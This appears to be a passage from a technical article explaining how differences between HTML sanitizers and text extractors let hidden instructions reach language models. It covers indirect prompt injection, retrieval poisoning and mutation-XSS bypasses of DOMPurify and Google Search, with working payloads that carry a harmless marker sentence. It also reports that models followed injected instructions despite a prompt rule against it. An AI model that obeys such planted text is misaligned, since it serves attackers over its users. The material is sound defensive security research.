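# Parser differentials between content sanitizers and the text extractors that feed language models

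## How a web page becomes text for a language model

A language model takes text as input, but a web page arrives as bytes of HTML, the markup language of the web, with scripts, menus and styling mixed in among the sentences. Before an AI assistant can answer a question from a page, a program called a text extractor converts the page into plain text or Markdown, a lighter markup language that uses asterisks for bold type and hash signs for headings. Because strangers write most web pages, many systems also run a sanitizer, which parses untrusted content, removes what its rules forbid and returns the rest.

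The sanitizer and the extractor each contain a parser, software that turns a string of characters into a structure such as a tree of elements. In security research, a parser differential occurs when two parsers interpret the same input differently and a security decision depends on the difference. For example, a sanitizer may detect no hidden instruction in a page and let it through, but the extractor may parse the same characters as text containing an instruction and pass it to the model.

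The route is easiest to follow with a very small page:

```html
<!doctype html><p>Café <b>open daily</p><!--The kettle is green.--><script>count()</script><p>Tea &amp; cake
```

The page has one mistake, an unclosed bold tag (`<b>`). The text between `<!--` and `-->` is a comment, which browsers do not display. The comment contains a harmless marker sentence, "The kettle is green", where an attacker would put an instruction.

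### From bytes to a tree

The first step is to decode the page's bytes into characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, "Café" is the five bytes `43 61 66 C3 A9`, and the last two make the é. A decoder that assumes windows-1252, an older Western European encoding, turns the same bytes into `CafÃ©`. WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, the part of the HTML standard that browser makers follow, ranks the clues to the right encoding. A byte order mark at the start of the file takes priority, followed by the server's header and then a declaration inside the page. If all three are missing, the browser guesses or uses a default that usually depends on the user's language.

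A page can declare its character encoding in its own HTML, so a browser may have to start reading the page before it knows how to decode it. To find the declaration, browsers quickly scan roughly the first 1,024 bytes. *The HTML parser*, a chapter of a Leanpub book by Simon Pieters, describes this scan as essentially a simplified HTML parser. It skips comments but not `style` elements, so text in a stylesheet that looks like an encoding declaration counts as one. The full parser may later find a different declaration and start again. Even a single browser can therefore interpret the same bytes in two ways, and WHATWG warns that differences in the handling of invalid bytes can allow script injection. In the café example, the server names UTF-8 in its header, so the é is decoded correctly.

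Next comes tokenization. The tokenizer goes through the characters one at a time and groups them into tokens: tags, comments, stretches of text. It is a state machine, which means that it is always in one of a fixed set of states, and the next character determines both the state it moves to and whether a token comes out. In ordinary text a `<` moves it to the "tag open" state. A letter there begins a start tag and a slash leads towards an end tag, while a digit makes the tokenizer treat the `<` as text after all. The standard lists 84 such states. From the café page they produce this series:

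```
doctype      html
start tag    p
characters   "Café "
start tag    b
characters   "open daily"
end tag      p
comment      "The kettle is green."
start tag    script
characters   "count()"
end tag      script
start tag    p
characters   "Tea & cake"
end of file
```

The sequence `&amp;` is a character reference, an HTML code that stands for a character, and the tokenizer has already replaced it with `&`.

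A second state machine, the tree builder, takes each token as it comes and assembles the DOM tree, the tree of elements, text and comments on which everything later depends:

```
html
├─ head
└─ body
   ├─ p
   │  ├─ "Café "
   │  └─ b
   │     └─ "open daily"
   ├─ comment: "The kettle is green."
   ├─ script
   │  └─ "count()"
   └─ p
      └─ b
         └─ "Tea & cake"
```

Several elements in this tree have no counterpart in the source. The author typed no `html`, `head` or `body` tags, so the tree builder added those elements, as the standard requires. It also added the second `b`. The tree builder keeps a stack of open elements and a separate list of formatting elements still in effect. The `</p>` tag removed the unclosed `b` from the stack but not from the list. When the tree builder reached the text in the next paragraph, it found the `b` on the list and created a new one to hold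 that text, so the tea and cake are also in bold.

Repairs can also move text. WHATWG gives the example `<table><b><tr><td>aaa</td></tr>bbb</table>ccc`, which has "bbb" in a part of the table where HTML does not allow text. The parser moves it in front of the table, a step WHATWG calls foster parenting. The source order is aaa, bbb, ccc, but a program that walks the finished tree from top to bottom gets bbb, aaa, ccc.

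### Why HTML parsers repair broken pages

A compiler would have rejected the café page at the unclosed tag, but HTML parsers accept it for historical reasons. According to Van Kesteren (2006), in *On error handling*, the specifications didn't define how to handle errors, so browser makers devised their own recoveries. Web authors wrote for browsers rather than the specification and came to rely on those recoveries, so competing browser makers had to reverse-engineer whatever the market leader did. Browser makers also faced commercial pressure because, according to Hantke and Stock (2022), in *HTML Violations and Where to Find Them*, users who saw a page fail blamed the browser and switched to another.

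The current HTML standard ended the guesswork by specifying how to recover from each error. It still allows a parser to stop at the first error whose recovery its developers don't want to implement, but according to Leanpub's chapter, no browser does this.

Returning to strict HTML parsing would break many websites. Hantke and Stock searched eight years of archived pages from more than 23,000 popular domains for HTML violations that attackers are known to exploit. Violations became slightly less common over that period, but over 68% of the domains still had at least one. They want browsers to phase out error tolerance, and estimate that automatic tools could correct up to 46% of the violations. However, they acknowledge that browser makers cannot tighten the rules at once.

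Checks that count any kind of error give higher figures. Techzine's *Nearly nine out of ten websites contain invalid HTML* reports on a crawl by the developer Théo Ducreux, who found errors on 87.2% of 2,656 popular home pages. Meiert (2026), who repeats a similar check every year, found that 1% of the most-visited sites had fully valid HTML. The two used different samples, and Meiert cautions that his data look more precise than they are, so the gap between about 13% valid and 1% valid probably means little. On either count, an extractor that rejected invalid pages would reject most of the popular web. Extractors therefore have to handle broken markup, but they don't have to do so exactly as a browser does.

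### Removing markup and escaping it

The sanitizer now gets the page. Suppose that its rules permit `p` and `b` elements and text, and forbid everything else. It parses the string into a tree like the one above, deletes the comment and the script with its contents, and is left with two paragraphs. The next program expects a string, so the sanitizer writes the tree back out as markup, a step called serialization:

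```html
<p>Café <b>open daily</b></p><p><b>Tea &amp; cake</b></p>
```

This new document, built from the tree, differs from the original in more than the deletions. It also contains the tags the parser added as repairs, which the café's web author never typed. The ampersand is `&amp;` again because the serializer escapes characters that would otherwise look like markup. Inside a few elements, such as `style`, `script` and `iframe`, the serializer writes text without escaping it, since an HTML parser treats their content as text anyway.

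WHATWG warns that parsing this string again may not return the tree that the sanitizer approved. The `pre` element, which holds preformatted text, is a harmless example. The parser drops a newline that comes straight after the `<pre>` tag, and the serializer does not put it back, so a block that opens with a blank line loses it after being parsed, serialized and parsed again.

Sanitizing is easy to confuse with encoding, also known as escaping, which removes nothing. An encoder replaces each character that has a special meaning in HTML with a character reference. Applied to the café page, it produces a string that begins like this:

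```
&lt;!doctype html&gt;&lt;p&gt;Café &lt;b&gt;open daily&lt;/p&gt;&lt;!--The kettle is green.--&gt;
```

A browser that receives encoded markup displays the tags as literal characters and runs no script. The *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommends encoding where a site should show exactly what a user typed, and sanitizing where users need to write formatted text. Justin Collins, who blogs about application security, distinguishes the two methods by reversibility, since anyone can decode encoded text to recover the original but cannot recover what a sanitizer removed.

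Both techniques were developed as defences against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in another person's browser. Encoding is often the better choice for that purpose, but it does little to protect a language model, which text can influence without running any code. An engineer who wants to keep words away from a model has to remove them. The encoded string still contains every word of the comment, and when an extractor decodes the references, the marker sentence comes out as ordinary visible text.

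OWASP also warns that developers can easily undo the protection of sanitizing if they modify the content afterward or pass it to a library that changes the string. A text extractor is one such library.

### Extraction, passages and the prompt

The extractor parses the sanitized string into yet another tree and tries to keep the main content while discarding navigation, advertisements and cookie banners. Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, compared 13 programs that do this, and their methods have little in common. Readability, from the browser maker Mozilla, scores parts of the tree by how densely text fills them. Trafilatura applies hand-written rules about where content tends to sit and falls back on a Readability-like method. ReaderLM-v2 is itself a language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and generates Markdown directly from the HTML. The six with the best overall scores came close to one another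 on articles but were well apart on forums and product pages. From the café page an extractor with Markdown output would return something like this:

```
Café **open daily**

**Tea & cake**
```

The marker sentence is absent, as it should be. The sanitizer parsed the comment correctly and deleted it, so the extractor had no comment to misparse.

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software stores a collection of documents, finds the passages that best match a question and puts only those passages in the prompt. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a test pipeline of this kind. It cuts each document into passages of a fixed size (they tried 256, 512 and 768), with neighbouring passages overlapping by 128. At the smallest size, the overlap is half a passage, so nearly every sentence in a long document appears in two passages.

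The pipeline then indexes the passages, by the words they contain or by numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and by default fetches the five best matches for each question. The café page is short enough to make a single passage, and a prompt that uses it might read:

```
Answer the question using only the passages below.
[1] Café **open daily** **Tea & cake**
Question: Is the café open on Sundays?
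```

### Indirect prompt injection and stored text

The developer's instruction, the passage from a stranger's website and the user's question reach the model as one continuous piece of text, and nothing in the format forces the model to treat the passage only as information. If the passage contains an instruction, the model may follow it. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in content that a model will read while doing a task for someone else. The attacker needs access only to that content, not to the assistant. Guo and Wei explicitly told the models in their prompt not to follow instructions found in the retrieved text, but the models still followed some of them.

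How long an injected sentence stays dangerous depends on where the text goes next. If an assistant reads a page once, answers and discards it, the sentence has one chance to work. If the passage is stored in a knowledge base, the system retrieves it whenever it matches a question. A passage that ranks among the top five for one question in fifty would reach the model about twenty times over a thousand questions, mostly for people who have never visited the source page. An attacker can also try to make the planted text surface more often by biasing the index or the search, which Guo and Wei call retrieval poisoning. An assistant's memory prolongs the effect in the same way, because the assistant saves notes in one session and adds them to the prompt in later ones.

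Storage also makes a sanitizer's mistakes last. Guo and Wei's pipeline sanitizes documents as they enter the collection, which takes less work than sanitizing them for every question. If the sanitizer misses something, a later patch applies only to documents added after it, and the old entry stays unchanged until somebody deletes it or processes the source again.

### How many parsers the page has met

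On the shortest route, two complete HTML parsers interpret the café page, one in the sanitizer and one in the extractor. Real systems often add more parsers. Some pages show their content only after their scripts have run, and Foley collected these by loading them in headless Chrome, a browser without a window. A pipeline that does the same has a third HTML parser at the front, and its sanitizer receives the HTML that the browser serialized, not what the server sent. If no header names the encoding, the browser also does a quick scan of the first bytes to look for it. If the extractor outputs Markdown, a Markdown parser also interprets the text when later software splits it at its headings or displays it to a user.

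The sanitizer and the text extractor often use different parsers, written by different people. Guo and Wei sanitized with DOMPurify, a JavaScript library that OWASP recommends for protecting browsers and that relies on the HTML parser of the environment it runs in. Resiliparse, one of the extractors in Foley's comparison, has its own parser, written in C++ and Cython. A developer could run one after the other without checking whether they build the same tree from the same malformed page. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024) examined that question for sanitizers on web servers and visitors' browsers, and found that their parsers commonly diverge. When the page is going to a language model, the text extractor replaces the browser as the program that parses the sanitizer's output.

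## What a parser differential is, and what it is not

The definition has four parts. S is the sanitizer, which takes a page as a string and returns another string. C is the sanitizer's own parser, M is the extractor that feeds the model, and P is a rule that the model's text must satisfy, such as not containing the marker sentence. A parser differential causes a failure when there is an input x for which

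```
C(S(x)) satisfies P, but M(S(x)) does not.
```

M(S(x)) is the text the extractor outputs. C(S(x)) is the text it would output if it worked from the tree that C builds. The extractor's choices about what to keep, such as dropping menus or comments, are the same in both cases, so only a difference in parsing can make the two texts differ.

The formula uses S(x) because the extractor never receives the original page. It includes the rule P because two parsers may disagree about blank lines on every page without letting anything unsafe through. If C(S(x)) violates P, the sanitizer has failed even under its own parser, either because its rules permitted the text or because the markup changed when parsed again, as in mutation XSS. If the sanitizer and the extractor use the same parser with the same settings on the same string, C and M are the same function and no such x exists.

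As an example, take a sanitizer that keeps comments because its developers know that the extractor discards them. It receives this page:

```html
<p>Café open daily</p>
<!--> The kettle is green. <!-- -->
```

Suppose C looks for the end of a comment by searching for the next `-->`. It finds one at the end of the second line, so it treats the whole line as a single comment, and S returns the page unchanged. M follows the HTML standard, in which `<!-->` is a complete, empty comment. M therefore parses the sentence after it as ordinary text, followed by a second comment.

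```
C(S(x)) = "Café open daily"
M(S(x)) = "Café open daily The kettle is green."
```

A browser would also display the sentence, so a visitor to the page could read it. Only the sanitizer mistook it for a comment.

### Insertion and evasion

Researchers studied the same problem in network security in the 1990s. A network intrusion detection system checks copies of passing traffic for signs of an attack, while the receiving computer, or host, interprets the traffic independently. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that an attacker can make the detection system and the host reconstruct different messages from the same packets.

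Suppose the monitor searches for the word ATTACK and each packet carries one letter. In an evasion attack, the host accepts a packet that the monitor rejects. If the monitor rejects the second A, it reconstructs ATTCK and raises no alarm. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the host rejects, such as an extra X, and reconstructs ATXTACK. An attacker can arrange this by limiting how many routers the packet can cross, so that it reaches the monitor but expires before reaching the host.

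HTML parsers rarely reject anything, but they can disagree about whether some characters are text or part of something the extractor discards. The two-line page is a case of evasion, because the model receives a sentence that C did not count as text. Insertion becomes possible if the parsers swap places, so that C follows the standard and M searches for the next `-->`. Let the rule forbid the phrase "the kettle is green", and let the page be:

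```html
The kettle is <!--> not <!-- --> green.
```

C finds two comments with the word "not" between them, so the sanitizer passes the permitted sentence "The kettle is not green." M treats everything from the first `<!--` to the final `-->` as one comment, so it drops "not" and outputs "The kettle is green."

A monitor has to accept exactly what the host accepts. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* explains that a monitor less strict than the host is open to insertion, and a stricter one is open to evasion. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found all four vulnerable to both attacks.

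Some of the flaws were simple mistakes, such as not verifying a checksum. Others had no fix within the monitor, because it lacked the information needed to interpret the traffic correctly. For example, operating systems differed in how they reassembled overlapping fragments, so the right interpretation depended on which one the host ran. Developers of a general-purpose sanitizer have a similar problem if they don't know which extractor will parse its output. But a sanitizer can remove ambiguous markup because it rewrites the page, whereas the monitors only watched traffic. Network engineers later took a similar approach with traffic normalization.

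### Hidden text, rendering and cloaking

An attacker can often hide text from people without a parser differential. Suppose a sanitizer allows paragraphs to have a `style` attribute and receives `<p style="color:white">The kettle is green.</p>` on a white page. Both parsers find the same sentence in the same paragraph, so C(S(x)) and M(S(x)) both violate P. This is permitted hidden text, which the sanitizer parsed correctly and its rules allowed. Because the parsing was already correct, preventing this could take a change to the rules, and changing the parser would not help.

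A rendering difference is a mismatch between what a person sees on screen and what an extractor outputs. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) defines it formally for Office documents. For a file f, E(f) is the text the extractor produces, and H_R(f) is what a person sees when the application R displays the file. The definition includes R because Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently. In one of Li's examples, a spreadsheet cell stores the number 1,000,000 with a format that displays amounts in thousands. Excel shows $1,000, but several widely used extractors return 1,000,000.

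Li's files are valid, and the attacks do not depend on flaws in the parsers. In a study of ten extractors, Li found 19 places in Office files where at least one extractor read content that a person could not see, and 12 where at least one dropped content that a person could see. Permitted hidden text is therefore only one source of rendering differences, which also include missing passages, altered values and text in a different order. The definition of a rendering difference involves no sanitizer, so one can occur without a parser differential. A parser differential can also occur without a rendering difference, as on the two-line page, where the visitor and the model get the same words.

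Cloaking happens earlier, on the web server. The server recognizes an AI crawler, perhaps by its network address or user-agent string, and sends it a different page from the one it sends to people. The two pages are separate inputs, and every parser may interpret each one the same way. The sanitizer still receives the crawler's version and can remove forbidden text from it. Investigators need a copy of what the crawler received, because if they open the address in a browser, they will find nothing wrong. An attacker could also combine the two methods by sending the crawler a page that exploits a parser differential.

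### Borderline cases

An image's alternative text describes the image for people who cannot see it. Given `<img src="cup.jpg" alt="The kettle is green.">`, most sighted visitors would see only the cup, but many extractors would output "The kettle is green." Both parsers find the same `alt` value, so this is permitted hidden text. It would be a parser differential if the parsers disagreed about where the attribute ended and C assigned the sentence to an attribute that the extractor ignores.

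The second case is a paragraph such as `<p class="note">The kettle is green.</p>`, where a separate stylesheet hides everything in the class `note`. The sanitizer and the extractor may never download the stylesheet. Both parse the text as an ordinary paragraph, and nothing in the HTML indicates that a visitor cannot see it. This is a rendering difference and also permitted hidden text, although the sanitizer cannot detect that it is hidden. Ptacek and Newsham would call the text's visibility ambiguous, because determining it requires a second source of information.

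The comment-keeping sanitizer can fail with or without a parser differential. Suppose it receives a well-formed comment, `<!--The kettle is green.-->`, and somebody has replaced the extractor with one that outputs comments. Both parsers identify the comment correctly, so there is no parser differential. The sanitizer's rules need to change because the developers' assumption about the extractor is out of date. With `<!-->`, by contrast, the same sanitizer fails even if the extractor discards every comment it finds.

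The `noscript` element holds content for browsers that do not run scripts, and the HTML standard specifies two ways to parse it. If the scripting flag is on, as in an ordinary browser, the parser treats everything up to `</noscript>` as text. If the flag is off, it parses the content as markup. A plain sentence inside the element appears in the tree either way, so an extractor that outputs it is passing on permitted hidden text. But the flag matters when the element contains a comment like this one:

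```html
<noscript><!-- </noscript> The kettle is green. --></noscript>
```

A sanitizer with the scripting flag off parses the line as a `noscript` element containing one comment and, if its rules allow both, returns the line unchanged. An extractor with the flag on ends the element at the first `</noscript>` and treats the marker sentence as ordinary text. This is a parser differential, even though both parsers follow the standard.

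### Certificates and a survey of causes

Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009), in *PKI Layer Cake*, found similar problems in certificates, the signed files that browsers use to check a website's identity. A certificate authority is supposed to issue a certificate only to someone who controls the domain it names. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, describe an attack in which the owner of badguy.com requests a certificate for `www.bank.com[NULL].badguy.com`, where `[NULL]` is a zero byte. The authority reads the whole name and confirms that the applicant owns badguy.com. A browser that stops reading at the zero byte then shows the visitor that the site is bank.com.

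Sassaman (2011), in *Interesting fun with Verisign and X.509 by Kaminsky, Patterson, Sassaman*, a message to a mailing list, said that the main companies affected had fixed most of the certificate flaws before the first public talk. He thought that the paper's main contribution was its method, which researchers could also apply to other formats. Later work did find parser differentials in many of them. In 2023, Ali and Smith traced 18 examples, some of them older than the certificate research, to eight root causes:

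| Root cause | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programming bug | Android app packages | The verifier read a length as a negative number, so it checked different bytes from those Android extracted |
| Disputed delimiter | Online shop software | A check accepted a file name ending in "html", but the call that opened the file stopped at an earlier zero byte |
| One format inside another | Zoom chat | Two parsers split an invalid character differently, so one message became two |
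| Different standard forms | F5 network equipment | One server kept the part of a web address after a semicolon and another removed it |
| Ignored meaning | GitLab | A proxy ignored a header that changed the type of request, but the server behind it obeyed the header |
| Ambiguous meaning | Repeated names in a web address | The Go language's library returns the first value and the Django framework returns the last |
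| Human misreading | PDF attachment | An attacker named the file so that its name read like part of the program's own message |
| Ambiguous specification | Email addresses | Some parsers allow an underscore in the host name and others reject it |

The table does not show how common each cause is. Ali and Smith chose bugs whose causes they could establish from public information, and limited the number in each category. A single bug can also have several causes.

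One of their programming bugs closely resembles the two-line page. In 2020, a researcher known as Siguza reported that several XML parsers in Apple's iOS accepted the invalid comment `<!--->` but interpreted it differently. One treated it as the start of a comment and ignored what followed, while another treated it as a complete comment and kept parsing. Because iOS stores apps' permissions in XML, an attacker could exploit the difference.

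Ali and Smith use "parser differential" more broadly than the formula defines it. In the GitLab case, they say, comparing parse trees would not have revealed the problem, because the programs interpreted the header differently. In the PDF case, one of the two readers is a person. Under this broader usage, Li's spreadsheet would also count. The narrower usage is more helpful for deciding what to repair, because giving the sanitizer and the extractor the same parser would fix the two-line page but not the spreadsheet.

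Ali and Smith also correct an earlier model, in which two parsers accept the same valid input and build different trees from it. In many real cases, the input is invalid and both parsers should have rejected it. For example, Kallus and Smith (2023), in *dippy_gram*, gave six Python parsers the malformed web address `.://example.com`, and all six accepted it. Three took the dot as the scheme, the part where `http` normally goes, and `example.com` as the host. One took the dot as the host, one treated the whole string as a path, and one left every field empty.

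Kallus and Smith attribute many such differences to two competing standards, one of which lets each developer decide how to handle errors. HTML is less prone to them because it has a single set of recovery rules, but two parsers that are both supposed to follow those rules can still disagree if one has a bug or their settings differ.

### What formal language theory shows

Ideally, a developer could prove that two parsers agree on every input. Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem using grammars. A grammar is a set of rules for generating strings, and the strings it generates make up its language. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize any regular language. Context-free languages may contain nesting of any depth, so recognizing them generally takes a stack, a memory in which the machine adds and removes items at the top. A context-free language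 is deterministic if a stack machine can recognize it without ever choosing between moves.

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) applies results about grammar equivalence to security. For regular and deterministic context-free languages, a procedure can decide whether two grammars generate the same language. For context-free grammars in general, the question is undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer it correctly for every pair. Sassaman and colleagues concluded that designers should keep data formats simple enough for equivalence to be decidable. Otherwise, they argued, different developers cannot guarantee that their programs interpret a message identically.

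Although equivalence is undecidable in general, a proof about two particular grammars may still be possible. If two context-free grammars generate different languages, a program that tests all strings in order of length will eventually find a string that only one of them generates, but if the languages are the same, it will run forever. Limiting the input length would make the search finite, but nobody could complete it even for files of 1,000 bytes, because there are more than 10^2400 of them.

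The result has little bearing on HTML for a more basic reason. It concerns which strings a parser accepts, and a parser that repairs every error accepts every string. Two such parsers accept the same language even if they build different trees. Kallus and Smith make a similar distinction in testing. They call a disagreement an exit status differential if one parser accepts an input and another rejects it, and an output differential if all the parsers accept the input but return different values. A tester who compared only acceptance would miss almost every disagreement between HTML parsers.

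Whether two grammars also build the same trees is a separate question, known as strong equivalence. Ali and Smith point out that it is decidable for all context-free grammars, even those for which equality of languages is not. The method can be shown with two small grammars that generate sums:

```
Grammar 1:   S → S+a   or   S → a
Grammar 2:   S → a+S   or   S → a
```

Both generate `a`, `a+a`, `a+a+a` and so on, so their languages are the same. To compare the trees, put brackets around the right-hand side of every rule, so that `S → S+a` becomes `S → [S+a]`. The string `a+a+a` then comes out differently:

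```
Grammar 1:   [[[a]+a]+a]
Grammar 2:   [a+[a+[a]]]
```

The brackets record how each grammar groups the string. Two grammars build trees of the same shape exactly when their bracketed versions generate the same language. The bracketed versions are deterministic, so the comparison is decidable. Ali and Smith suggest using this method to look for parser differentials, but leave that to future work and expect real parsers to complicate it.

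### Two real HTML parsers

The main difficulty with HTML is that its standard describes a long algorithm, and it is hard to derive a context-free grammar from it. The algorithm is deterministic in the everyday sense that the same input and settings always produce the same tree. But an HTML parser sometimes searches its whole stack before deciding what to do, while an ordinary stack machine examines only the top.

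*Reachability Analysis of the HTML5 Parser Specification* (Minamide and Mori, 2012) models part of the algorithm with a stack machine that can check its entire stack against a pattern. In theory, such a machine can be converted into an ordinary stack machine, but its set of symbols grows exponentially. The model covers 24 elements and nine of the parser's modes. It leaves out formatting elements such as `b` because the parser rewrites its stack to repair them. It also starts after tokenization, so it could not have detected the disagreement over `<!-->`.

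Minamide and Mori used their incomplete model to generate 353 documents designed to test both outcomes of every condition in the rules they had modelled. When they gave the documents to web browsers, they found several compatibility problems.

Even a complete proof about the standard would apply only to programs that implement it exactly. WHATWG says its parsing section covers browsers and data mining tools, and the latter description fits many text extractors, but developers do not always follow that section. Real parsers can also be hard to compare with any formal model. Ali and Smith found that developers often scatter parsing code throughout a program, and one parser they examined used the command-line search tool `grep` to look for a keyword.

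A single page can prove that a sanitizer's parser and an extractor's parser differ, but in practice the evidence that they agree comes from tests. html5rw, a parser written in OCaml, passes all 8,888 tests in the shared html5lib-tests collection, according to its *HTML5 Parser Test Suite*. The tests cover encoding detection, tokenization and tree construction, including misnested markup such as `<a><p></a></p>`. If a sanitizer and an extractor both used parsers that passed, developers could expect them to agree on many common errors, but an attacker can look for an input that the tests do not cover. Fuzzing, which generates large numbers of random inputs, reveals more differences, but Ali and Smith caution that it cannot show that none remain.

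## Mutation cross-site scripting: markup that changes when it is parsed twice

A sanitizer can fail even if the next program uses exactly the same parser. Let t be the tree that the sanitizer approves. The next program receives t as a serialized string and parses it again, so the approval applies to the second tree only if

```
parse(serialize(t)) = t
```

HTML does not guarantee the round-trip condition, which requires a document to stay the same when it is parsed, serialized and parsed again. Some changes are harmless, such as a `pre` element losing a leading newline. Others turn text or an attribute's value into markup. In mutation XSS, an attacker writes markup that is harmless when first parsed but becomes active when a browser parses it again.

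The HTML standard contains a short example of a tree that does not survive the round trip, which Bentkowski (2020), in *Mutation XSS via namespace confusion*, used as the starting point for an attack. HTML does not allow one form inside another. To enforce this, the parser sets a pointer when it opens a form and ignores any further `<form>` tag while the pointer is set. A `</form>` tag clears the pointer, even if other elements inside the form are still open. An author can therefore nest two forms by closing the first one too early:

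```html
<form id="outer"><div></form><form id="inner"><input>
```

The `</form>` tag clears the pointer, but the `div` is still open, so the parser puts the second form inside the `div`, which is inside the first form. The serializer writes that tree out neatly:

```html
<form id="outer"><div><form id="inner"><input></form></div></form>
```

The early `</form>` is gone, so on the second parse the pointer is still set when the parser reaches `<form id="inner">`. Following the standard, as it did on the first parse, the parser ignores the tag, and the input ends up in the outer form.

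### Browsers that rewrote their own markup

Researchers first encountered mutations as browser bugs. In 2006, a user reported a fault in a browser's print preview. Hasegawa found the next year that the browser was changing the quotation marks around attributes when it serialized the page. In 2013, *mXSS Attacks*, by Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues, showed that this was one of at least seven kinds of mutation and gave the class its name.

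Most of their attacks involved `innerHTML`, a property that lets a script on a page treat an element's contents as a string. Getting the property serializes the contents, and setting it parses a new string. Hasegawa's case looks like this, with a harmless `title` attribute in place of a script:

```html
<img src="cup.jpg" alt="``title=kettle">
<IMG alt=``title=kettle src="cup.jpg">
```

The first line is the attacker's input, in which `title=kettle` is part of the image's alternative text. The second is how Internet Explorer serialized the image, without the quotation marks. Internet Explorer also accepted backticks as quotation marks, so on the next parse the alternative text ended after the two backticks and `title=kettle` became a separate attribute.

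Other mutations came from escape codes in stylesheets, which some browsers decoded during serialization. In every kind of mutation except the backtick one, an attacker could add several layers of encoding, and each use of `innerHTML` would remove one. A string could therefore stay harmless through one round trip and become active on the next.

Heiderich and colleagues found mutation flaws in almost every webmail service they examined, including Hotmail and Yahoo! Mail. Often a message was harmless until the recipient clicked "Reply" and the service used `innerHTML` to copy it into the editor. All the sanitizers they tested were also vulnerable, including HTML Purifier and AntiSamy. About a third of the 10,000 most popular websites contained code that could trigger a mutation, but a site is at risk only if that code handles untrusted content, which the figure doesn't measure.

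Sanitizers on web servers had difficulty stopping these attacks because the markup they received looked harmless. To catch every attack, a sanitizer would have had to simulate the mutations of three families of browsers without damaging ordinary messages. HTML Purifier's developers could work around individual bugs, for example by adding a space to the end of an attribute's value so that Internet Explorer kept the quotation marks. Heiderich and colleagues mainly reported the bugs to browser makers, who fixed several of them. At the time, the researchers attributed the mutations to each browser's private optimizations, which suggested that better browsers would solve the problem.

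### The noscript bypass in Google Search

In 2019, Masato Kinugawa found a flaw in Google Search that did not depend on a browser bug. According to Acunetix's *Are you sure that your website is safe from Cross-site Scripting*, a developer had removed a sanitization step from Closure, a JavaScript library that Google Search used, on September 26, 2018, apparently because it interfered with the page's design. Kinugawa's input relied on the `noscript` element, whose content an HTML parser treats as text or markup depending on the scripting flag. With the marker sentence in place of his script, it was:

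```html
<noscript><p title="</noscript>The kettle is green.">
```

The sanitizer used the browser's parser, but it parsed the input inside a `template` element, where the scripting flag is off, so it produced a paragraph whose `title` attribute contained inactive text. The page then inserted the serialized string into an ordinary `div`, where the flag is on. This time the parser ended the `noscript` element at the first `</noscript>`, in the middle of what had been the attribute, and the rest became part of the page.

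Google Bug Hunters' *XSS in Google Search* confirms that the cause was the difference between parsing with JavaScript enabled and disabled. Writers usually describe the case as mutation XSS, but it is also a parser differential. The string would have survived a round trip with the flag off both times:

```
parse_off(serialize(t)) = t
parse_on(serialize(t))  ≠ t
```

Google restored the deleted step on February 22, 2019. The vulnerable code had been in use for about five months, and Acunetix could not determine whether anyone else had found the flaw in that time. Security engineers often recommend sanitizing in the browser so that the same parser handles the content twice, but Kinugawa's input shows that the parser's settings must also match both times.

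### Namespace confusion

The next attacks exploited the way HTML includes drawings and formulas. An HTML parser places every element in one of three namespaces, each a set of elements with its own parsing rules. Most elements are in the HTML namespace, but an `<svg>` tag switches the parser to the SVG namespace, for drawings, and a `<math>` tag switches it to MathML, for mathematical notation. In HTML, `style` is a raw-text element, so the parser treats everything up to `</style>` as text, but in SVG and MathML it is an ordinary element that can contain other elements and comments.

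In namespace confusion, an attacker gets the parser to put an element in one namespace on the first parse and another on the second. Securitum, a Polish security company, published a bypass of this kind for DOMPurify in 2019. It began with `<svg></p>`. Chrome and Safari turned the stray closing tag into an empty paragraph inside the `svg` element and serialized the result as `<svg><p></p></svg>`. On the second parse, the opening `<p>` tag made the browser close the `svg` element, because HTML paragraphs aren't allowed inside SVG, so everything after it moved from SVG to HTML. The contents of a `style` element there were now parsed as raw text, so text that had been safely inside an `id` attribute became markup.

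Bentkowski, who also worked on the 2019 bypass, achieved the same effect in 2020 with nested forms. He used an exception in the MathML rules. The `mtext` element holds ordinary text within a formula, so elements directly inside it are normally in the HTML namespace, but an `mglyph` element directly inside `mtext` is in the MathML namespace. If an HTML element comes between the two, `mglyph` is in the HTML namespace.

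His input is shown here with the marker sentence in place of an image that ran a script:

```html
<form><math><mtext></form><form><mglyph><style></math>The kettle is green.
```

On the first parse, the early `</form>` clears the form pointer, so the parser can create a second form inside `mtext`. That form separates `mglyph` from `mtext`:

```
form
└─ math (MathML)
   └─ mtext (MathML)
      └─ form (HTML)
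         └─ mglyph (HTML)
            └─ style (HTML)
               └─ "</math>The kettle is green."
```

The `style` element is in the HTML namespace, so its content is text, including the characters `</math>`. DOMPurify's rules allowed every element in the tree, and it had nothing to delete. It serialized the tree as a single string, which has line breaks here only to fit the page:

```html
<form><math><mtext><form><mglyph><style></math>
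The kettle is green.</style></mglyph></form></mtext></math></form>
```

On the second parse, the outer form is still open when the parser reaches the second `<form>` tag, so it ignores that tag. Nothing now separates `mglyph` from `mtext`, so `mglyph` is in MathML, and so is the `style` element inside it. The `style` element is no longer raw text, and the parser treats `</math>` as a real closing tag that ends the formula:

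```
form
├─ math (MathML)
│  └─ mtext (MathML)
│     └─ mglyph (MathML)
│        └─ style (MathML)
└─ "The kettle is green."
```

An extractor that discards the contents of `style` elements would output nothing from the first tree but would output the marker sentence from the second. An attacker who wants to run a script needs the second tree to contain an element that executes code. Attacking a language model is easier, because the sentence only has to move out of a place that the extractor ignores. A sanitizer could therefore pass every test for script attacks and still let through a mutation that exposes hidden text.

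DOMPurify's developers released a fix, version 2.0.17, on September 18, 2020. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Cross-site Scripting in dompurify* (2020) attributes the flaw to the round trip. Unlike the mutations of 2013, this mutation would occur even in a browser that followed the standard perfectly.

### Bypassing the patch

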